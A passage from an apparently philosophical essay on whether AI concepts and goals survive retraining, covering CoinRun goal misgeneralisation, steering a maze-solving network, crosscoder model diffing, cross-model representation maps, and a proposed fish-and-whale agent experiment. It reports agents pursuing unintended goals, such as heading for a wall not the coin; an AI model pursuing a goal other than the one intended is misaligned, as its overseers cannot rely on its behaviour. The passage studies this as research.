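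Some philosophers would look for the answer in the history of training. According to *teleosemantic* theories, what a state represents depends on the function for which selection preserved it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's weights functions in a similar way, since it keeps the weights that reduce error. In CoinRun, however, tracking the end wall was useful because it led to the coin. The function of the agent's states could therefore be described as finding the wall or as finding the coin, just as the toad's states could be described as being about dark moving objects or about flies. The training history alone isn't enough to predict what the agent will do when the coin is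 no longer at the wall.

Later researchers built on these experiments. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (Armstrong et al., 2023) reported that an agent based on Armstrong's ideas about concept extrapolation could handle the moved coin without any new reward information from the changed levels. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) found that a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes pursued different goals in different contexts. Eleven channels in the network tracked the cheese's position, and the researchers could partly redirect the agent by altering them.

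The maze experiment combined a feature test with a choice test, which gave better evidence of a goal than either would alone. But altering those channels changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, not which things it counted as cheese. This was closer to giving the fish AI a false report of where the fish were than to giving it a new concept of fish.

### Whether concepts survive retraining and transfer

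Engineers often upgrade a model by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on new examples. *Model diffing* compares the model's internal features before and after. One method, the *crosscoder*, learns a single dictionary of features for both versions, so that researchers can see which concepts the versions share. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues applied it to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and its chat version. They found that the standard way of training a crosscoder can make a concept look new in the chat version when the original model already had it. A different training rule greatly reduced the problem.

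Comparing separately trained models is harder. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) ran images from eight standard datasets through 1,697 vision models and recorded each model's activity just before its final classification step. They describe concepts as forming compact clusters, with related concepts close together, consistently across models and datasets. Yet two models with similar content can arrange it in incompatible ways if they differ in architecture, training data or even the random numbers used to start training.

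A feature test based on one model could miss the same concept in another model that represents it along a different direction. Suppose one model represents a cod as the point (1, 0) and a diamond as (0, 1), while another represents the cod as (0, 1) and the diamond as (−1, 0). The cod and the diamond are equally far apart in both models, and rotating the first arrangement by 90 degrees gives the second. But an engineer who measures how far the second model's cod lies along the first model's cod direction will get 0, and may wrongly conclude that the concept has disappeared.

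To correct for this, one can fit a map from one model's activity to the other's. Pandolfo and colleagues compare three methods of fitting such a map. They measure how closely the mapped activity reproduces the second model's own activity and how accurately images can be classified from it. The first measure is evidence of whether the models represent images in the same way, and the second of whether they can classify them alike. A map could do badly on the first and well on the second, in which case the models would represent images differently but still classify most of them the same way.

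These maps have an advantage over de Blanc's, which relied on structure alone and so couldn't distinguish a coin lying heads up from one lying tails up. Pandolfo and colleagues gave every image an identifier, so the methods can match the two models' responses to the same photograph. Engineers who upgraded the fish AI could likewise show both versions the same cod.

But a good map doesn't show that two models draw a boundary in the same place. In one of the vision models, photographs of flowers from different collections fell in the same region, and one direction separated whales and dolphins from furry aquatic mammals. A model can make that distinction whether or not it groups whales with cod. These models also only process images and don't act on them, so the results are about concepts, not goals.

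### Changing a concept and measuring what the system pursues

To test the fish case directly, researchers would have to change an AI's concept of fish and then measure what it pursued. Existing methods of editing models suggest that the first step would be difficult. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who located a language model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers can edit such a model so that it places the tower in Rome and advises visitors to fly there. But when asked which tower Rome has, the edited model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. An edit to "fish" might similarly change what the AI says about whales without changing the concept that guides its choices.

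A better experiment could use agents that rescue animals in a simulated sea. Researchers would train three groups, and each group would learn the concept of fish differently:

- by consulting an expert's list, which the expert sometimes revises;
- by applying a fixed description, "finned animal that lives in the sea";
- from photographs of cod and sharks.

Each group would need perhaps twenty networks with different random starting weights, because networks in the third group might differ in how they end up treating whales. Before the upgrade, the researchers would check that each agent counted whales as fish and chose to save 40 fish and 80 whales over 100 fish. They would set aside any agent that didn't, since its concept of fish would already exclude whales.

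They would then edit each remaining network so that whales no longer activated its fish feature, without retraining the parts that choose between plans. They would give other copies an edit of the same size that was unrelated to whales, to check that editing alone didn't disrupt the agents' choices. Then they would run all three tests, checking whether the feature was still there, which animals the agent counted as fish, and which plan it chose.

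If an edited agent switched to the plan that saves 100 fish, this would show that its choices depend on the feature, but not that its goal survived, because the edit would have the same effect on an agent that wanted to protect finned sea animals. Researchers would also have to give unedited copies the facts about whales, through observations and expert reports, and let them accept the new concept, refuse it, or accept it and rewrite their goal. If agents that had learned from the expert's list stopped protecting whales, while agents that had learned the description found a way to keep protecting them, that would be evidence that the two groups had different goals all along. The agents would have to receive no further rewards for saving either kind of animal during the experiment, since those could teach them a new goal.
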